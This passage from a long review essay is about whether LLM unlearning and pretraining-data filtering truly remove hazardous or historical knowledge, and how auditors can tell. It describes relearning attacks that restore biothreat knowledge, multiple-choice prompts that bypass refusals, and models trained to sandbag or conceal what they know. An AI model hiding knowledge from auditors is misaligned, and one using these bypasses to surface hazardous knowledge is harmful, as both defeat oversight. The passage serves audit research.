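Guessing gives 25% on the biothreat questions and on MMLU. The filtered models did about as well as guessing when they weren't shown the answer options, but nine or ten points better when they were, possibly because the options still contained clues. General ability barely changed. Even the unfiltered model lacked expert knowledge, since the researchers trained it only until it reached 50% on the original biology questions. It's therefore hard to say how well a similar filter would work in a far more capable model, although Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew, up to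 1.8 billion parameters.

The most important result is that the filtered models still showed substantial resistance after further training on up to 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text, over 10,000 steps. They resisted it more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. Still, 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the original training. The paper concedes that an attacker with the resources to run a hundred steps can probably run thousands, and suggests that good text would be harder to obtain. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* notes that the durability of filtering in models of proteins and DNA was still an open question, although developers already rely on filtering there.

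*Deep Ignorance* also tried teaching models false biology, by having another model rewrite the forget set with errors and mixing the result into the training data. This didn't suppress the knowledge any further and often raised the models' scores. The paper suggests that thousands of separate errors may not add up to a coherent false belief. But a government's cover story is coherent, and newspapers may repeat it for years, so this result is weak evidence that a developer couldn't train a model to blame the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak on tainted meat.

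### What relearning implies about the word "removed"

Before any further training, filtering did about as well as circuit breaking, which, like RMU, disrupts a finished model's activations on hazardous text. When *Deep Ignorance* continued training on Wikipedia text unrelated to biothreats, the filtered models' biothreat scores stayed the same, but circuit breaking soon stopped working. Li and colleagues similarly found that a model treated with the forerunner of RMU regained its lost hacking knowledge after further training on general computing text. Text about databases and web development doesn't explain how to attack a computer, so much of the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

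Results from training on text that does contain the missing knowledge are harder to interpret, because a model that never had the knowledge would learn from it too. The experiment therefore needs such a model for comparison. Rathi and Radford made this comparison using medicine as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge. They trained each model on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained without medical documents needed 1.5 times as many tokens to reach that point as one that had learned medicine and then gone through RMU.

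A model trained with token filtering needed 13 times as many. This technique hides medical words and phrases and leaves the rest of each document in place. Before relearning, the largest model trained this way predicted medical text about as well as an ordinary model trained with a seven-thousandth of the computation. For document filtering, the fraction was about a thirtieth. Token filtering might suit a text like the trial record of a poison-gas programme, where only some passages are hazardous, but Rathi and Radford tested it only on medicine.

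Glarou and Jaggi found that a model trained on filtered data needed 0.10 million tokens of medical papers to catch up, while one also trained against medicine needed 2.09 million, about twenty times as many. (At 113 million parameters the gap was only threefold.) Such training can therefore make a model slower to learn medicine than one that had never read about it, which is also a mismatch by the strict definition of unlearning. If a model were unusually slow to learn about one particular massacre, an auditor could reasonably suspect that somebody had trained it to be.

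These token counts are comparable only within a single study. They are far smaller than the 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two studies use different measures. A model can quickly get better at predicting medical papers, partly by picking up their style, and still be unable to answer difficult questions about them.

Private details can survive unlearning, even though they are supposedly the best case for it. In *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) taught a model the birth years, blood types, postcodes and insurance numbers of 400 invented people and then applied five unlearning methods. After one of these, a form of gradient ascent, the model typically answered questions about postcodes with nonsense, but with full access to its weights the researchers still recovered up to 97% of the postcodes. Current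 methods may well also fail to delete the names of a massacre's victims.

For most unlearning, "suppressed" is therefore a more accurate word than "removed". Falling scores show that the model has stopped giving the answers. To claim that the knowledge is gone, a developer should at least show that the model relearns it no faster than a model that never had it. Publishing the weights of an unlearned model may let attackers recover most of the knowledge a biosecurity team tried to remove, or let historians recover most of what a censor tried to erase. Users of a chat service usually can't retrain the weights, so suppressed knowledge is as inaccessible to them as deleted knowledge.

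### Damage to neighbouring knowledge

Developers usually look for side effects in the overall MMLU score, but an average over 57 subjects can hide the loss of one. When Li and colleagues applied the forerunner of RMU to Zephyr-7B, the overall score fell from 58.5% to 57.0% and college biology hardly changed, but virology fell from 52.4% to 22.9%, slightly below chance. If MMLU included the history of biological weapons as a subject, an equally large drop there would lower the average by only about half a point.

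In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) measured how far the damage from unlearning spreads. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten topics and built 100 forget sets from them. In one experiment, they ran gradient ascent on a Llama model with eight billion parameters and then tested it with multiple-choice questions. Accuracy fell by 9.3 points on the passages in the forget set, by 3.6 points on other passages about the same topic, and by 2.9 points on the remaining topics. Gentler methods removed less of the target knowledge and did less damage elsewhere, but for every method and model they tried, accuracy fell most on the forget set and least on the remaining topics.

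They summarise the spread as a ratio based on perplexity (PPL), a measure of how badly a model predicts a text:

$$\rho = \frac{\log\big(\text{PPL}_e^{\text{after}} / \text{PPL}_e^{\text{before}}\big)}{\log\big(\text{PPL}_f^{\text{after}} / \text{PPL}_f^{\text{before}}\big)}.$$

Here $f$ is the forget set and $e$ is some other set of passages. A $\rho$ of 0 means the unlearning left the other passages intact, and a $\rho$ of 1 means it damaged them as much as the forget set. The averages from the Llama experiment give a $\rho$ of about 0.78 for passages on the same topic and 0.52 for passages on other topics. Su and colleagues could also predict much of the variation in $\rho$ before running the unlearning, mainly by comparing the two sets of texts. A developer could use such a forecast to check whether a planned biosecurity removal endangers passages about Sverdlovsk, which would make it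 harder to claim afterwards that the damage was unexpected.

Other recent work also finds that damage concentrates near the forget set, meaning on text that produces similar activations in the model. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) measures this effect, and *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) proves a version of it for simple models. The second paper counts only losses that retraining without the forget set would have avoided. This is the right comparison because a model retrained without any virology papers would presumably also know a little less biology.

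The damage can also depend on what else is in the prompt. Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RA²*, gave altered models harmless MMLU questions, sometimes with a WMDP question in front. A model altered with RMU scored 56.4% on the harmless questions alone and 29.4% with the hazardous question in front. It correctly named chlorophyll as the pigment that makes plants green, but when the question followed a preface that mentioned biosecurity, it answered "This is a saaaa". With the researchers' own method, which moves activations on hazardous text towards those on ordinary text, the score fell less, from 56.6% to 43.0%.

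This is a bad sign for historical knowledge, because a question about Sverdlovsk will usually mention the hazard, anthrax, alongside harmless content.

Filtering seems to do less harm to neighbouring subjects. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology and had no noticeable effect on more distant subjects. But the filtered models gave some strange answers about medicine, the filtered subject, and one described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. A model that never learned about a massacre might likewise make up an account of it, even if nobody had trained it on a false one.

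### Historical events close to a hazard

None of the four benchmarks tests whether a model still knows the historical events around a hazard. WMDP classes such history as material to forget, and RWKU's neighbouring questions cover facts related to famous people. The harmless questions that Ling and colleagues used come from a general test. A developer could accidentally remove a model's knowledge of the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak and still report good results on all four.

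The nearest thing to evidence that filtering out hazardous knowledge also removes history is a sample of documents that the weak filter in *Deep Ignorance* discarded. They include a news report about oil prices during the Omicron wave of COVID-19 and a Wikipedia article about a 2020 college basketball tournament that organisers abandoned because of the pandemic. *Deep Ignorance* lists non-technical texts about the economic and social effects of COVID among the filter's common mistakes. The researchers deliberately set the filter to remove too much rather than too little, which is sensible for biosecurity, but it also discarded part of the record of a recent disaster that nobody wanted to hide.

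A lot of writing about the pandemic must have survived the filter, because many documents contain fewer than two of the listed terms. The paper's general tests would barely detect a gap in knowledge of 2020, so the size of the loss is unknown. The models are public, so anyone could ask the filtered and unfiltered versions who took the hospital records in Sverdlovsk, or why a basketball tournament ended early. If only the unfiltered version could answer, the filter would probably be the cause.

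### Knowledge from documents and search

A model's answer depends on both its weights and the text in the prompt. If the prompt includes a paper that contains the answer, the model mostly has to find the right sentence and reword it, which it can learn to do from text on any subject. Let $q$ be a question, $y$ the correct answer and $d$ a document that contains $y$. Filtering lowers $\pi_\theta(y \mid q)$, the probability of the answer given the question alone, but can leave $\pi_\theta(y \mid q, d)$ high.

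*Deep Ignorance* tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt. Models with circuit breaking resisted answering even then, because the method disrupts how a model processes hazardous text, whatever its source. Combining filtering with circuit breaking helped, but no model withstood further training combined with documents in the prompt.

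This is a serious weakness for hazardous knowledge, particularly in models that can search the web. The researchers argue that if a search tool can find the information, an attacker could find it without the model. That seems a little too reassuring, since a model can also explain and combine what it finds. They also see an advantage, because a company could connect a filtered model to a database of sensitive papers for trusted users and withhold the database from everyone else.

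The same weakness is mostly helpful when the missing knowledge is historical. A model with no information about a massacre can still summarise a truth commission's report if a search finds one. But it may fail to search when a question is vague. The search must also return accurate sources, and the office that ordered the removal may control the search index too. Sometimes the best source is missing altogether, like the hospital records that the KGB took from Sverdlovsk.

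Circuit breaking or RMU could do more harm here than filtering. If a developer used either to remove knowledge of a massacre, the model might be unable to summarise a newspaper article about the massacre that a reader had pasted into the prompt. The reader would at least notice the failure, because they would have the article to compare with the model's answer.

Xu and colleagues warn that tests of a model's weights can't establish that a deployed system has lost information, because that information may remain in search indexes, caches or an assistant's saved memories. A filter in the product can also hide what the weights still contain. Anyone who reports that a model does or doesn't know about an event should therefore say whether they tested the weights alone or the whole product, and whether search was on.

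## Tests of whether knowledge is gone or hidden

If a model attributes the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak to tainted meat, the reply alone doesn't show whether the correct answer is hidden or was never learned.

Refusals are also hard to interpret. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used 213 sets of matched prompts. Each set contained a question that a model should decline because it can't know the answer, one that it should decline for safety, and a similar but answerable version of each. The two kinds of refusal read much alike, and they also start out alike inside the model. The shift in activations between an answerable prompt and its declined version pointed in a similar direction for both kinds, with a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 (1 would mean the same direction). The differences appeared mainly in later layers,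 which users can't see.

Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, measured how little a model's answers reveal about whether knowledge is gone or hidden. Kaleem taught two small language models the birthplaces of invented people, then produced versions known in advance to either lack or retain the facts. Some versions never saw the facts. In others, Kaleem applied the unlearning method NPO but froze the lower layers, so the facts had to remain there even after the model stopped giving them. A good test should distinguish the hidden facts from the absent ones.

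Kaleem scored each test by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random item from one group above a random item from the other. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. Tests based on the models' answers, including answers to reworded questions, scored 0.51 to 0.58, while tests based on the models' activations or on further training scored 0.65 to 1.00.

### Multiple-choice questions bypass refusals

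When a model refuses, an auditor can first ask the question in another form. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, made an open-ended version of each WMDP question on hazardous knowledge by removing the answer options. They put each open-ended version to Llama-3.1-8B ten times and to Qwen3-8B eight times. Both models almost never refused the multiple-choice version, even when they refused the open-ended version most of the time. They also picked the correct letter about as often on those questions as on questions they never refused.

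The researchers traced this to the request for a letter. In Llama, the probability of the correct letter jumps between layers 15 and 18. With an open-ended question, the tendency to refuse builds up gradually from around layer 11, but with a multiple-choice question it never forms. When the researchers disabled the components that most strongly favour answer letters, the probability of a refusal rose only slightly, from under 1% to about 5%, and the effect was weaker in Qwen.

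A WMDP score measures what a model knows, but it is weak evidence of whether the model would tell a user. If a model refuses to discuss a massacre but reliably picks the right commander from four names, it still has the knowledge, and an auditor can find this out without special access. A score near 25%, the level expected from guessing, is less informative because unlearning also lowers multiple-choice scores, and developers can train a model to choose wrong letters on purpose.

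### The Probe of Internal Recognition

Some forensic examiners use the Concealed Information Test, in which they show a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible alternatives and look for a stronger bodily response to the true one. In *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, Dingeto (2026) adapted the test to language models' activations and called the result the Probe of Internal Recognition (PIR).

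The model reads a question together with its answer options. At one chosen layer, a program records the activations at the last token of each option, written $x_j$ for option $j$. It then needs to know what recognition looks like in this particular model. For that it uses a set $K$ of questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything:

$$w = \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{q\in K}\big(x_{q,\text{correct}} - \bar{x}_{q,\text{wrong}}\big), \qquad r_j = x_j \cdot w.$$

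Here $\bar{x}_{q,\text{wrong}}$ is the average over the wrong options, so $w$ is the typical difference between a correct option and the wrong ones. The score $r_j$ measures how far option $j$ lies in the direction of $w$, and the option with the highest score counts as the one the model recognises.

Real activations are lists of thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose $w$ is (2, 1) and the question asks what caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. These activations are invented:

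| Option | Activations | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A. Tainted meat | (1, 1) | 2×1 + 1×1 = 3 |
| B. A release from a military facility | (3, 2) | 2×3 + 1×2 = 8 |
| C. Contaminated water | (1, 0) | 2×1 + 1×0 = 2 |
| D. Imported wool | (0, 1) | 2×0 + 1×1 = 1 |

The model recognises B. If it replies A, an auditor can subtract the score of the reply from the highest score, which gives 8 − 3 = 5. Dingeto uses this difference to flag concealment:

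$$D = \max_j r_j - r_{\text{reply}}.$$

A large $D$ means that the model recognises one option and gives another. If the model had never learned the answer, the four scores would probably be close together, and $D$ would be small whatever the model replied. The auditor doesn't need to know the right answer to calculate $D$. But Dingeto takes $w$ for this purpose from an earlier checkpoint, a copy of the model saved before the change, so that the concealment can't distort it.

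Dingeto instructed eight models from five families to answer contrary to what they knew. PIR picked out the concealed answer with an accuracy of 0.70 to 0.87, compared with 0.28 to 0.40 on questions whose answers the models didn't know and 0.25 for guessing. It also worked on models trained to underperform, with an accuracy of 0.85 on Dingeto's own example, 0.93 on another team's model that answered properly only when given a password, and 0.90 on one whose knowledge was hidden by circuit breaking. Preparing the method with ten known questions was enough to reach 0.82 on one model.

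Recognition also seems to influence the model's choices. When Dingeto added $w$ to the activations of a wrong option, the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 chose that option 19% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions of the same size.

Unlearning had a very different effect from concealment. After RMU, accuracy on Gemma 2 fell from 0.85 to 0.39, close to the 0.35 for unknown questions. On a Qwen model, it fell from 0.85 to 0.36 with RMU and to 0.38 with NPO. The result was less clear on Zephyr-7B, where accuracy was 0.51 after NPO.

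These are averages over many questions, and PIR is less reliable on a single question. $D$ distinguished hidden answers from unknown ones with an AUROC of 0.72 on Dingeto's own model and 0.85 to 0.89 on the other team's two models. An auditor should therefore ask dozens of questions about an event and not rely on any single result.

PIR can't distinguish erased knowledge from knowledge that the model never had, as Dingeto acknowledges, because both leave the scores flat. Testing an earlier checkpoint can tell them apart. If the old copy recognised the answer and the new one didn't, that would mean something changed in between. PIR also finds the option that the model treats as correct, which may be false, and this is a bigger problem for history than for biology. If nearly all the training text blamed tainted meat, the model would recognise option A, reply A and show no sign of concealment.

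A provider who trains a model against a particular test can defeat that test.

### Activation fragmentation

Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, devised a test that needs neither answer options nor an earlier checkpoint. It compares a question about some subject with the same question after a program has replaced the identifying name. Let $h(q_i)$ be the model's activations on question $i$ and $h(a_i)$ its activations on the anonymous version. The difference

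$$\Delta_i = h(q_i) - h(a_i)$$

cancels most of what the two have in common, such as grammar and wording, and leaves the contribution of the name. If the model knows a lot about Harry Potter, then questions about his school, his parents and his owl should all shift the activations in roughly the same way. If the name means nothing to the model, the shifts should scatter. Peleg and colleagues call this scatter fragmentation.

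To measure it, they sort the differences into ten batches, find the average direction of each batch, and calculate the mean squared distance between those directions. The squared distance is 0 for identical directions and 2 for perpendicular ones.

They compared 96 questions about Harry Potter with 100 about the invented authors in the TOFU benchmark. In all ten models they tried, the questions about invented authors produced more scatter, with an average gap of 1.20 on the scale just described. This difference is large, but the comparison is about as easy as it could be, because Harry Potter is one of the most written-about characters in the world and nobody had ever written about the invented authors. A massacre that a few local newspapers covered would fall somewhere in between, but nobody knows where, because the researchers tested only English questions on mostly fictional subjects.

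The researchers then tested whether fragmentation predicts how easily someone can recover knowledge after unlearning. They applied five unlearning methods to three models and three subjects (Harry Potter, *Star Wars* and Shakespeare) and attacked the results in four ways. When attackers put helpful examples in the prompt, they recovered less knowledge from more fragmented models (rank correlation −0.51). On related measures, more scatter went with easier recovery in two other attacks, an automated search for a prompt that breaks the unlearning (+0.45) and direct manipulation of the activations (+0.48). No measure correlated reliably with the results of the fourth attack, which tries to detect whether a model was trained on a given text.

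Correlations of this size account for about a quarter of the variation, and their sign depends on the attack, so an auditor can't use fragmentation as a simple measure of whether knowledge is hidden or gone. Peleg and colleagues suggest that examples in the prompt work through a single coherent direction, while the other attacks work better when there are many directions to exploit. They haven't tested this explanation.

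Fragmentation is more useful as a warning that removal may have failed even when a model can no longer answer questions on the subject. After gradient ascent, Llama-3-8B scored zero on questions about a subject it was meant to forget, but its fragmentation had barely changed from that of the original model.

### Information that survives in the altered model

An auditor who has both the earlier checkpoint and the altered model can ask how much information the two share. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, let $Y$ be 1 if a text belongs to the forget set and 0 if it does not. $B$ stands for the original model's activations on the text and $U$ for the altered model's. The mutual information $I(Y;B)$ measures, in bits, how much $B$ reveals about $Y$, and one bit settles a yes-or-no question with even odds. They split it into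 two parts:

$$I(Y;B) = I_{\text{unlearned}} + I_{\text{residual}}.$$

The unlearned part is the information available only from the original model. The residual part is available from both the original and the unlearned model, so it survived unlearning. The residual part is estimated by training one simple classifier on each model's activations to recognise forget-set texts and requiring the two classifiers to agree.

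| Llama with 8 billion parameters, TOFU | Unlearned (bits) | Residual (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| NPO | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| RMU | 0.81 | 0.08 |
| Retrained without the forget set | not reported | 0.002 |

The retrained model has almost no residual information, as it should. NPO and RMU scored nearly the same on TOFU's own measure of forgetting, 0.69 and 0.72, although NPO left three times as much residual information as RMU. Across three models, residual information correlated at 0.45 to 0.71 with the success of two attacks that restore forgotten knowledge. These correlations were somewhat stronger than those for fragmentation, and they had the same sign each time.

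The two parts should add up to the same total for every method, because $I(Y;B)$ depends only on the original model. They add up to 0.63 for gradient ascent and 0.89 for RMU, so it is safer to read the figures as a ranking. The estimate of residual information is also a lower bound, so a high value is much stronger evidence that knowledge remains than a low value is that it is gone.

Goel and colleagues measure whether a model can distinguish forget-set texts from other texts. This works for TOFU because all the invented authors are alike, but it is harder to apply to historical knowledge. Any competent model can distinguish an article about a massacre from one about football, even if its training data never mentioned that massacre, so the residual would be high even after a perfect deletion. The residual would be meaningful only if the comparison texts described similar events.

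### Audits against a retrained reference

A retrained reference can expose faults in the tests as well as in the removals.

Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, fine-tuned small models on 1,000 records, then made reference models by repeating the process without 200 of them. A common test of deletion compares how well a model predicts the deleted records with how well it predicts records it never saw. If the AUROC is close to 0.5, the model predicts both groups about equally well, and the auditor concludes that it has forgotten the deleted records. On a collection of book passages, the reference model based on Qwen scored 0.257, so it failed the test even though it could not have learned the 200 records in fine-tuning.

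This happened because the unseen passages used for comparison came from different books than the deleted ones, and the test was picking up that difference. When Gulati and Wunder used unseen passages from the same pool as the deleted ones, the reference scored 0.523.

Even a corrected test can reward damage. On the new comparison, an aggressive form of gradient ascent scored 0.501, which looks perfect, but it had badly degraded the model. In another series of runs, several settings passed the test while the model's perplexity on the records it should have kept rose by a factor of at least 12. Gulati and Wunder therefore require three more things of an altered model:

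- Its loss on the deleted records must move at least half as far as retraining would move it.
- Its loss on the kept records must move by no more than a fifth of that distance.
- Its perplexity on kept and new text must rise by no more than 10%.

None of the approximate methods passed all the checks in any setting tested. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and the deletions involved only fine-tuning.

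A retrained reference also shows what a model should still be able to do after a deletion. *Can You Delete a Year of Market Data?* (Ye, 2026) studies models that forecast share price volatility. These are not language models, but they are small enough to retrain in 3 to 18 minutes, so Ye could build 3,200 pairs of models, one trained with some part of the data and one without it. In one case, a model trained on data that included 2020, the year of the COVID crash, ranked that year's shares by volatility with a correlation of 0.55. The reference, which had never trained on 2020, reached 0.51, so most of the apparent knowledge of 2020 was inference from other years.

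The correct target for the deletion was 0.51. One unlearning method aims for predictions no better than noise, and as Ye pushed further toward that goal, the model's skill on later data fell from 0.49 to 0.42. Likewise, if deleting one newspaper's archive makes a model do much worse than its reference on questions about a massacre, the model has lost more than the archive.

Ye also found that an exact deletion can be almost undetectable. The models had memorised very little from most years other than 2020, so models trained with and without data from one of those years behaved alike. If an audit finds no trace of the deleted data, the deletion may have worked, or it may have failed and the test was too weak to detect the failure.

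Providers can produce evidence more cheaply by comparing the altered model with the original. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, use the average drop in log-probability over the $n$ tokens of an answer:

$$G(x,y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\big[\log \pi_0(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_1(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big].$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the original model, $\pi_1$ is the altered one, and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before token $t$. If $G$ is large on the forget set and close to zero on the retain set, the provider can show that the model changed on the right data. None of eleven unlearning methods combined this kind of evidence with thorough forgetting, intact knowledge elsewhere, and outputs that don't reveal the removal to outsiders.

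Tiwary and colleagues also showed that a provider can create such a gap deliberately, so the gap doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards Reliable Forgetting* that a model can pass one check of unlearning and fail another, so a simpler risk is that a provider publishes only the favourable result.

### Why a reference for pretraining is rare

Language models learn most of what they know, including nearly everything about history, during pretraining, the long first stage of training. Retraining at that scale costs about as much as building the model did, and because training involves chance, an auditor would ideally want several retrained models as references. Peleg and colleagues call the expense prohibitive, and Tiwary and colleagues treat such a reference as something for research only. A developer who could afford to retrain would have little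 reason to use an approximate method, since, as Gulati and Wunder point out, the retrained model can replace the old one.

A second obstacle is finding every document that should be missing from the reference. This is feasible for 200 chosen records but very hard for a widely reported event. Outsiders usually can't do it at all, because they don't have the training data. Gulati and Wunder state that their audit depends on knowing exactly which records a model trained on, and that this is impossible when the pretraining data is unknown.

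The public pairs of filtered and unfiltered models from *Deep Ignorance* are a partial exception. No one seems to have released such a pair for a political event.

Filtering makes the problem worse. If a developer leaves a massacre out of the training data, no earlier checkpoint contains it, so PIR and the information decomposition have no copy of the model with that knowledge to compare against. The activations would show that the model doesn't know about the massacre, but not whether somebody filtered it out or the documents were too rare for the model to learn about it.

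### The two meanings of "erased"

Dingeto classifies RMU and NPO as erasure. But further training often brings the supposedly erased knowledge back, so "suppressed" seems a better word for most unlearning. These findings are compatible because "erased" can mean two different things.

Under Dingeto's criterion, knowledge is erased if no prompt, password or trigger recovers it while the weights stay fixed. Dingeto doesn't dispute that a little training may restore it. The strict definition requires the model to match the retrained reference, so it must also relearn the material as slowly as the reference does. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) places a stage between silence and true forgetting, in which the knowledge is weaker but still in the model. It calls true forgetting in large language models an open challenge.

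Kaleem's experiment shows how a model can meet the first standard but fail the second. The table compares altered versions of a Qwen model with one that was never trained on the facts. A value of 0.5 means the test doesn't distinguish the two, and a higher value means the altered model shows more sign of the facts.

| Test | Facts hidden in frozen layers | After NPO | After RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
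| Linear probe on the last layer | 0.83–0.88 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.50 |
| Logit lens on the middle layers | 0.88–0.99 | 0.32–0.42 | 0.76 |
| Relearning | 0.65–0.80 | 0.58–0.61 | 0.82 |

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts the fact, here a person's city of birth, from the model's activations. The logit lens shows what the model would answer if its calculation stopped at a middle layer. The relearning test trains the model on half of the people it was made to forget and measures how much it improves on the other half. The relearning range for the frozen layers also includes results from GPT-2.

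After RMU, the probe detects none of the facts, but the model relearns them much faster than one that never had them. RMU disrupted the form in which a probe could read the facts but left whatever makes them easy to relearn. NPO produces a weaker version of the same pattern. The tests used models with fewer than a billion parameters and one invented fact per person, so the exact values won't carry over to large models, but the tests will probably still disagree.

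Whether a model meets the first standard also depends on the strength of the auditor's method. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) replaced the simple probe with a small decoder that writes out an answer in words from the activations at a given layer. They trained it on part of the forget set and tested it on the rest. Asked in which year a television presenter had hosted a stag party, a model altered with NPO answered 2004, while the decoder, reading layer 28 of the same model, gave the correct year, 2005. The decoder also recovered information from models altered with RMU, although linear probes had indicated success. PIR is also a linear method, so a stronger method might still recover the answers even after PIR falls to the baseline.

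Kaleem found that removed knowledge can be distinguished from knowledge that was never there by an unusually low probability for the right answer. The test requires only the probabilities of the model's answers. A model that was never trained on facts about a person should not rate the true birthplace as especially unlikely. For the version of GPT-2 that never saw the facts, the average log-probability of the right city was −9, or about one in 8,000. After unlearning with NPO, it was −33 or lower, or less than one in 200 trillion. Part of the drop was general damage, since the probabilities also fell for people whom no version had learned about. But in every unlearned model that Kaleem tested, they fell further for the people whose facts had been unlearned.

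The auditor still needs a comparable model that never learned the facts, and such a model may not exist. Where one does, the comparison could help detect erased history. If a model assigns a much lower probability to a release from a military facility than the comparison model does, somebody may have trained it to avoid that answer. But training on thousands of articles that blame tainted meat could also lower the probability, so the auditor would have to check what each model was trained on.

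## Tests that find out which subject was removed

An auditor can only test a model's knowledge of the Sverdlovsk outbreak after thinking to ask about it. Unlearning researchers rarely face this problem, because they choose the forget set themselves. An outside auditor who suspects historical erasure usually can't see the forget set, since developers seldom publish it and a censor has reason to hide it.

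An auditor who asks a model about a long list of historical events may mostly find events the model never learned, rather than events a censor removed. Suppose the list has 100,000 events and the model was too small to learn 30% of them, which leaves about 30,000 gaps. If a censor removed ten events, only about one gap in 3,000 would be the censor's work. The list would also omit many events that only a few local newspapers covered, which are probably the easiest to remove. The auditor therefore needs evidence that appears when an event was removed but not when the model never learned it.

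### Unusual refusals

A model's refusals can reveal which subject was removed. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* describes a way to search for forgotten subjects using only the model's written answers. The searcher doesn't have the forget set, the original model or the weights, but does have questions that the developer meant the model to keep answering. Those questions supply candidate names and typical wordings. The searcher combines the names and wordings into new questions, then asks more questions about the names that keep producing refusals.

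The researchers tested it on three models with seven or eight billion parameters and three unlearning methods. One method was NPO. Another, direct preference optimization (DPO), teaches the model to prefer a refusal to the original answer. The third, LUNAR, moves the model's activations towards those that normally accompany "I don't know". When a model had forgotten one subject, the search identified it every time, on all three datasets:

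| Dataset | Candidates | Questions asked | Share of forgotten questions reconstructed | Share of reconstructed questions that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUSK | 71 names | 500 | 86% | 68% |
| PISTOL | 552 ordered pairs of names | 1,000 | 95% | 66% |
| TOFU | 223 names | 5,000 | 87% | 58% |

Asking more questions didn't always help. On PISTOL, where the target is a relation between two names, asking all 18,216 possible questions picked out the right pair in only 89% of runs. The models had also started refusing questions about neighbouring pairs, and a simple ranking couldn't separate those pairs from the target.

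Thorough forgetting didn't hide the subject either. After NPO on PISTOL, the models' answers to the forgotten questions shared no words with the correct ones, yet the search reconstructed 96% of those questions. A developer can therefore get a perfect score for suppressing an answer even if the refusals still reveal the question.

The method suits some kinds of historical erasure. A model that describes Sverdlovsk's factories and theatres but refuses to discuss April 1979 would show the kind of contrast the method looks for. But the forgotten name must also appear in questions the model still answers, and a village known only for a massacre might not appear in any. The datasets are also much tidier than history. TOFU's authors are invented, and DUSK and PISTOL repeat fixed question patterns with different names. When the models had forgotten two subjects, the search still ranked both at the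 top, but it sometimes misjudged how many there were. For one pair of TOFU authors, it got the number right in only four of nine runs.

The biggest limitation is that the model must visibly refuse. If it fluently blames tainted meat, there is no refusal to find.

In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) searched for refusals without a list of candidate names. They got the model to name subjects it avoids, checked whether it refused to discuss them, and used each confirmed subject to look for more. On Tulu-3-8B, whose safety training data is public, this method found 83% of the 36 kinds of request the model had learned to refuse. Asking the model for a list found 77%, so the repeated search seems hardly worth the extra effort for that model. But on a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, only the repeated search found the politically sensitive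 subjects.

The search also found political refusals in a compressed copy of a model that the company Perplexity had released as free of such censorship. Perplexity had checked its model with a fixed set of questions, which can detect only the refusals that the question writers anticipated. This kind of search is good at finding suppressed knowledge but probably useless for finding knowledge that has been removed, because a model can name a forbidden subject only if it still contains knowledge of that subject.

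### Erased concepts in image models

An auditor who has both the original and the altered weights can use the difference between them as evidence of what was removed. The best demonstration comes from models that generate pictures or video from text. In *Your Unlearning Gives You Away*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) consider a publisher who erases some concepts from a public model and releases the result without saying which ones.

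They subtract the old weights $W$ from the new weights $W'$ to get the change, $\Delta W = W' - W$. Then they look for the words on which this change acts most strongly. For a single block of weights, and leaving out several refinements, the score of a candidate word $c$ is

$$s(c) = \frac{\lVert \Delta W\,x_c\rVert^2}{\lVert \Delta W\rVert^2}.$$

Here $x_c$ is the list of numbers that represents the word inside the model, scaled to length 1. The denominator is the sum of the squares of all the entries in $\Delta W$. Suppose "church" is (1, 0), "dog" is (0, 1), and the change is

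$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If "church" scores 9/10 and "dog" scores 1/10, "church" is the more likely target. To find several targets, the program adds words one at a time, counting only what each explains beyond the words already chosen. It stops when no remaining word clearly stands out.

Deng and colleagues tested this on many unlearning methods, with up to 20 concepts erased at once. In every setting, they recovered the exact set of erased concepts for at least 94% of the altered image models and at least 90% of the altered video models. They also tried comparing pictures from the original and altered models. When a publisher had erased five concepts, that approach found only 16% to 52% of them, even though the researchers specified that there were five to find.

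These results are impressive, but the targets were everyday objects and artists' styles, and each target had to be on the list of candidate words. A massacre may share its name with a city, have different names in different languages, or be known only by a date. Deng and colleagues didn't test language models, where knowledge of an event involves many names and sentences rather than one visual concept.

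Side effects can also mislead an auditor. *DriftScope* (Laria, Han and colleagues, 2026) searches for the words that two versions of an image model treat most differently. It was tested on both removals and additions. After one method had removed nudity, the top words included "body", "goddess" and "woman", which hint at the target. After another method had removed it, they included "seal", "cross" and "boyfriend". Removing the tench, a kind of fish, affected "book" and "calendar", neither of which suggests a fish. Laria and colleagues designed the tool to find unintended damage, not to identify the removed subject. They caution that its rankings mean little if a removal has damaged the whole model.

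### Comparing a language model with an earlier checkpoint

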